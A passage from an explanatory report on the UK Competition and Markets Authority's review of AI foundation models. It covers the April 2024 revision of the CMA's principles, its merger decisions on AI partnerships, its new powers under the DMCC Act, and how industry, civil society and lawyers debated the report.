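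In its April 2024 strategic update, the CMA warned more firmly about rules that only larger firms could afford to follow. It endorsed a House of Lords committee's recommendation that the government make market competition an explicit aim of its AI policy.

### The April 2024 revision

The CMA published its final principles on 11 April 2024, reducing them from seven to six by merging flexibility into choice. It explained that both principles had the same aim of ensuring choice in how to develop, release and deploy models. The revised choice principle covers consumers as well as businesses. It still protects flexibility, because it includes the ability to switch services, use several at once and move data between them.

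Other changes made the principles more specific. Diversity now covers a variety of foundation models to suit different needs, as well as a variety of business models. Under transparency, deployers should make clear when a service uses a foundation model. Under accountability, firms should take "positive action" to protect consumers. The CMA also added a warning to fair dealing about partnerships and vertical integration that insulate firms from competition.

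These additions reflect a change in what worried the CMA most. In its update paper, the CMA named three risks:

- Firms that control critical inputs, such as compute or data, may restrict access to them to shield themselves from competition.
- Powerful companies could use their position in existing products, such as search engines or office software, to distort customers' choice of AI services.
- Partnerships between important firms could reinforce or extend the market power they already have.

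The start-up with the writing assistant is particularly exposed to the second risk, because its rival's assistant is already on customers' screens. The CMA had also counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon or Nvidia. It accepted that such deals could be essential to independent developers, but noted that some firms might have structured them to avoid merger control.

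The CMA only "urged" firms to align their practices with the principles. JD Supra's *The UK's CMA and AI Foundation Models* (2024) reported that in July 2024 the CMA joined the European Commission and the two US competition agencies in a statement on competition in generative AI that echoed the CMA's findings.

### From principles to powers

The CMA examined five AI deals under merger law and blocked none of them. It decided that four did not qualify for a merger investigation: Microsoft's investment in Mistral AI (May 2024), Amazon's partnership with Anthropic (September 2024), Google's partnership with Anthropic (November 2024) and Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI (March 2025). In the OpenAI case, it concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since moved to outright control. The CMA did treat the fifth deal, Microsoft's hiring of most of Inflection AI's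 staff, as a merger, but cleared it in September 2024 because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition. Merger law was a poor tool for enforcing what the principles said about partnerships, since in four of the five cases the CMA never reached the question of whether the partnership was harmful.

The DMCC Act's rules for digital markets, which came into force on 1 January 2025, gave the CMA stronger tools. They let the CMA designate a firm as having strategic market status if it has substantial and entrenched market power, and a position of strategic significance, in a digital activity linked to the UK. The CMA can then set binding conduct requirements for that firm. Each must serve at least one of three aims in the Act: fair dealing, open choices, and trust and transparency. These aims clearly overlap with the names of the principles, so the CMA can make much of the principles'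 content legally binding on a designated firm.

In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, and Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search designation covered AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in Google's results, but left out its Gemini assistant at that stage. In January 2026 the CMA proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of those summaries. Such requirements are made under the Act and apply only to designated firms.

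The Act's consumer powers took effect on 6 April 2025. They let the CMA act more quickly against misleading AI products and fine traders of any size up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. In its April 2024 update paper, the CMA had said it was ready to use these powers against firms in AI markets that break the rules. On its case page for the review, the CMA still presents the principles as the best guide for these markets and says it is embedding its AI work across the organisation.

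The Act lets the CMA fine the start-up without going to court if its assistant misleads consumers. The Act's digital markets rules will help the start-up against a supplier that favours its own assistant, but only if the CMA has designated the supplier for a relevant activity and set a requirement that covers the conduct. In April 2024 the CMA named productivity software as one area it might consider. Without a designation, the start-up has to rely on its contract and on general competition law, as it did in 2023.

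## How did industry, civil society and lawyers receive the report?

Most of the people the CMA consulted after September 2023 supported the idea of guiding the market with principles, but they disagreed about the details. Some critics who published their own views wanted the CMA to hold back, while others wanted it to break up partnerships between the largest companies and AI start-ups.

### The second round of consultation

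The fullest record of the feedback is the technical update report that the CMA published on 16 April 2024, which covers it principle by principle. After the September report, the CMA met more than 30 stakeholders to discuss it and held a workshop for 45 people from civil society and universities. In the US it spoke to developers, deployers and civil society groups, and it kept in touch with other regulators and governments. In early 2024 it asked about 20 stakeholders how the market and consumers' experience had changed.

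Almost all stakeholders thought the principles covered the main inputs and uncertainties. Some wanted to know which principles applied to which firms in the supply chain, how the principles related to the powers in the DMCC Act, and what words such as "open" and "interoperability" meant.

| Principle | Main feedback | CMA's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Chips were scarce, and large firms might win exclusive rights to data | No single source of data was essential yet, but one could become so |
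| Diversity | Models varied widely, though open ones relied on large companies | The market should keep offering models of different types and sizes |
| Choice and flexibility | Some feared exclusive contracts and technical barriers | Switching will always cost something, but firms should not add needless obstacles |
| Fair dealing | General support, with no requests for changes | Kept, with new wording on partnerships |
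| Transparency | Disagreement over when to tell users about AI | Deployers should make its use clear |
| Accountability | Developers and deployers share responsibility, and so do people who misuse models | Firms should allow for misuse when they design their systems |

Later feedback weakens one of the September report's more reassuring findings, that changing models was fairly easy. Stakeholders had told the CMA this in 2023, but when it asked again, most said they had never changed supplier. One stakeholder thought the cost of switching was manageable and similar to that of replacing other software.

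Several stakeholders wanted companies to tell consumers whenever they were dealing with AI. Others thought this unnecessary if the use of AI was obvious or the customer had knowingly signed up for an AI product, and one warned that too many notices would make products "clunky".

Firms also disagreed about what developers should tell the businesses that deploy their models. One stakeholder wanted developers to disclose their training methods, datasets and known biases. A developer replied that deployers should work out the risks of their own products, though it accepted that developers should describe a model's intended uses and limits. The CMA sided mostly with the deployers, because deployers cannot judge risks without knowing how a model was made. It had also heard that competition puts more pressure on developers to publish results on performance and accuracy than to publish weaknesses.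 If so, developers may not volunteer the information that deployers most need.

The CMA attributed nearly all the feedback to unnamed stakeholders, and its case page includes no individual responses, so it is hard to tell who said what. For example, one stakeholder found switching costs manageable, but the reader cannot tell whether it was a small customer or a company that profits when customers stay. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI do not appear to have published detailed responses to the September report, but that does not mean they approved of it.

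Industry bodies later made some favourable comments. *Competition in AI Foundation Models and the CMA AI Principles* (2025), from the Meta-backed policy programme Open Loop, called the CMA's collaborative approach "particularly welcome". The trade body techUK responded to the joint statement by the UK, EU and US authorities by asking for a balance between innovation and proportionate regulation.

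### Was it too early to intervene?

This argument began before the report was published. Two organisations with opposite views responded to the review's May launch on 2 June 2023.

The Center for Data Innovation (2023), a think tank that favours light regulation of technology, responded in *Comments to the Competition and Markets Authority on AI Foundation Models*. It compared the review to an investigation of search engines in 1996, when AltaVista, Excite, Lycos and Infoseek were popular. A regulator would have been studying the wrong companies. The Center argued that developers were already competing on accuracy, speed, cost and openness, and it cited a count of 80 models for clinical use alone. It wanted the CMA to intervene only if the regulator found evidence of economic harm.

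In their response, academics at the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub (2023), a publicly funded research programme, thought robust competition was unlikely because so few companies could afford the computing power. They also expected companies that sold access to a model to start selling applications built on it. Such a company could see how its customers used the model and then enter the most profitable markets itself. The academics preferred an immediate code of conduct to remedies after the damage was done.

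ARTICLE 19 and other campaign groups (2024), including Foxglove and the Open Markets Institute, later drew a lesson from search engines in *CMA's invitation to comment on AI partnerships and other arrangements*. They said the US government's case against Google showed the company spending more than $20 billion a year on partnerships and exclusive deals that protected its search business. They argued that authorities should have acted before Google's position became entrenched, because even a court victory would now be difficult to put into effect.

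Both sides are partly right about search. Nobody in 1996 could have known which company to watch, but an authority could have watched for exclusive deals by any company. This is a reason to prefer rules about conduct to early action against particular firms, and the CMA proposed something close to that in September.

Some critics of the September report thought the CMA should have committed to a forecast. Cowen, Yakhno and Russell, of the law firm Preiskel & Co, called the report "too indecisive" in *The shaky foundations of the UK's AI response*. They expected customised models and links with other online services to lock users in, and cited OpenAI's plan, announced on 6 November 2023, for a marketplace for customised versions of its GPT models. They thought these trends pointed clearly towards monopoly and that the CMA's refusal to say so was naive. But their evidence was mostly about what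 companies planned to do, and the CMA had already identified lock-in as a risk. Its caution was reasonable, given how little market data it had in 2023.

The CMA defended its timing in a letter to a House of Lords committee on 9 October 2023. Hayter (2023), a senior director in the CMA's Digital Markets Unit, repeated Cardell's argument for thinking early and added that the CMA was "ready to intervene where necessary". Hayter said many of the possible harms were familiar, but that language models could affect many markets at unusual scale and speed.

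By April 2024 the CMA was openly worried. In *Will Big Tech dominate AI?*, the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin described the first report as "largely neutral" and said the CMA's thinking had since "crystallised into concerns".

On 12 April, the day after the CMA published its update paper, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) warned the CMA against intervening "prematurely in a rapidly evolving market". The trade body wanted the CMA to judge each case separately, and cited a Copenhagen Economics study that found the market competitive across Europe. Cardell had made the opposite case a day earlier in the CMA's *Opening remarks at the American Bar Association (ABA) Chair's Showcase* (2024), arguing that fair and open competition allows start-ups to challenge, and perhaps overturn, the positions of today's largest digital firms.

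### Could voluntary principles restrain large firms?

Lawyers who advise companies did not treat the September report as an immediate threat. Cooley said the report identified no current competition concerns. Linklaters' *Carrot beats stick?* made the same point in its title, and Mills & Reeve's *CMA principles for regulating AI foundation models* called the principles "high-level and to be developed further". Law firms' clients include the companies concerned, so these notes suggest what those companies were hearing from their advisers. The advice changed after the update paper. In *UK Antitrust Enforcer Outlines Growing Concerns for AI Foundation Model Markets* (2024), Cooley expected the CMA to become much more active.

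ARTICLE 19 and its partners thought it "unrealistic" to urge firms to follow the principles. In their view, this amounted to asking dominant companies to give up the monopolistic behaviour of the past 20 years. They wanted remedies that change how a market is built, and offered two precedents:

- In 1956 the US Justice Department settled a lawsuit against AT&T, which then had a monopoly over American telephone networks. AT&T had to stay out of computing and let competitors use more than 7,000 of its patents without paying. The coalition cited research that found 25% more patents over the next five years in the affected fields than in similar ones, mostly from small and new companies.
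- In the UK, BT had to separate its broadband network, Openreach, from its retail business, and Openreach had to serve BT's competitors on the same terms as BT. Ofcom monitors the arrangement.

These examples show that strong remedies can help new companies without destroying an industry. They are less useful for deciding when a regulator should impose such remedies, because AT&T and BT had been entrenched for decades, whereas the CMA had not yet found that any company dominated foundation models.

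Cowen and his co-authors preferred a milder remedy, interoperability, which means making products from different companies work together. They cited IBM, which opened up its computer interfaces under pressure from US and European authorities. Some stakeholders doubted that this would work for foundation models, because developers build them in different ways from different data. Others feared that the largest companies would write the technical standards to suit themselves. The CMA shared that fear and accepted that interoperability might be difficult. It pointed to voluntary efforts such as ONNX, a common file format for moving models between software tools, and did not propose making interoperability compulsory. The IBM comparison is also imperfect, because two models can use the same interface and still answer the same question differently, so a business that switches has to test its product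 again.

The CMA relied on its legal powers to back up the principles, which it never claimed would be enough on their own. Hayter's letter shows how limited those powers were in practice. In October 2023 the CMA could not require a company to enter particular prompts into its AI system and hand over the results. The DMCC Act would allow such tests on designated firms, but Hayter said the new power would not extend to ordinary competition and consumer cases.

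Staffing was another constraint. The academics at the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub had asked for more resources for the Digital Markets Unit. When Hayter wrote, the CMA had nine data scientists and funding for five more. It found it hard to compete with private employers for people with AI skills, and it had never audited a large language model. The review had taken the equivalent of about ten full-time staff for four months. Because it had few staff and limited testing powers, the CMA depended heavily on what companies chose to tell it.

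### Do cloud partnerships help start-ups or absorb them?

CCIA argued that partnerships speed up innovation and create new markets by combining things neither partner has alone. Stakeholders told the CMA that partnerships remained an important source of funding for developers, and one said that smaller firms were finding it harder to raise money.

ARTICLE 19 and its partners saw a pattern of takeovers designed to avoid merger control. They quoted a 2019 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer told its chief executive that the company was "multiple years behind the competition" in the scale of its machine learning. Microsoft announced its partnership with OpenAI about 40 days later. They also quoted a partner at Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, on Microsoft's deal with Inflection: "You get the IP and team without FTC scrutiny or approval."

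The coalition's submission concerned three deals:

- **Inflection.** The start-up had raised $1.3 billion and made a chatbot, Pi, that competed with ChatGPT. Microsoft hired its chief executive and most of its staff and agreed to pay about $620 million to license its models. Inflection then turned to testing and fine-tuning models for other businesses.
- **Mistral AI.** Microsoft invested €15 million and gave the company access to its cloud. On the day of the announcement, Mistral released a closed model, having previously focused on open ones.
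- **Anthropic.** Amazon invested $4 billion and became Anthropic's main cloud provider. Anthropic was to train future models on Amazon's chips and give Amazon's cloud customers early access to some features.

The evidence is strongest for Inflection, a competitor that largely gave up its main business. It is weaker for Mistral. The CMA had also noticed Mistral's move towards closed models, but a young firm that needs revenue might have made the same move without Microsoft.

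The industry group CCIA quoted a finding that partnerships are less likely to harm competition if they involve little exclusivity and give the investor little privileged access to the start-up's technology. The coalition was also worried about exclusivity and privileged access. CCIA then wrote that "neither of those conditions" appeared to be met in Amazon's deal with Anthropic. Read literally, that supports the critics, but CCIA probably meant that neither problem was present.

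The CMA took a position between the two sides. It accepted that partnerships could help competition but said it would be "vigilant" in case large companies used them to "quash competitive threats". Its later merger decisions did not settle the argument, because most of the deals fell outside merger law.

### Do open models need protection or more safeguards?

Stakeholders had practical reasons for wanting open models to remain available. A business might use a closed model to build a trial product quickly, then switch to an open one to save money and avoid relying on a model that its developer could withdraw. University researchers can study and adapt open models that they could not afford to train. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, argued that outsiders cannot check many claims about a model's abilities without access to its weights.

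Some stakeholders worried that disproportionate regulation would hit open models hardest. The case for more safeguards is that people can easily misuse open models. The CMA replied that open and closed models both carry risks and need effective safeguards, and that the rules should not burden open models disproportionately. This is fair in principle, but it does not address the practical difficulty that a developer cannot recall an open model, while it can update or withdraw a closed one.

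Regulation may be a smaller threat to open models than their owners' commercial decisions. Of the models that Stanford researchers recorded between September 2023 and March 2024, 52 were open and 21 were closed or limited. But the CMA said that well-funded companies had made many of the most capable open models, and one stakeholder said that open development depended on continued support from large technology companies. Protecting open models from excessive rules would not ensure that those companies keep releasing them.

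### Should the CMA have left out copyright, privacy and safety?

The CMA had left these subjects mainly to other authorities. The Center for Data Innovation thought that existing sector rules, lawsuits and reputational risk already gave developers good reasons to make their products safe. It wanted regulators to set minimum safety requirements and not to hold AI to a higher standard than people.

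Academics at the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Hub saw gaps in the report. They wrote that language models had clearly absorbed large amounts of personal information and copyright material, so developers might already have broken the law. They wanted regulators to be able to inspect training data even where companies kept it confidential. They also warned that if many products relied on one model, a single flaw in it could make them all fail at once.

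That last risk is greater when fewer companies supply the models, which links safety to competition. The CMA made a similar point in its *AI Foundation Models Update paper* (2024), saying that diversity and choice make the economy more resilient in sectors such as finance, healthcare and defence.

Copyright was even harder to separate from competition. The CMA had warned that stricter enforcement could favour companies with their own data. Cowen and his co-authors added that it would also favour developers that had already trained on publishers' material. The CMA made a similar point in April 2024, and had also heard that customers cared about who would pay if a rights holder sued them. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had all promised to cover certain copyright claims against their customers, but stakeholders said not every developer could afford to. Uncertainty about copyright law therefore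 gave large suppliers a selling point that smaller ones might not be able to match.

The CMA replied that safety, data protection and intellectual property were not directly within its remit, but that it should make sure others understood how they affected competition and consumers. This division of work was reasonable for a short review but became harder to maintain once the CMA started writing binding rules. When the CMA proposed in 2026 to give publishers more control over how Google uses their content, CCIA's *Response to Consultation Publisher Conduct Requirement* objected to separate controls over AI training outside general search, arguing that they would interfere with the government's own policymaking.
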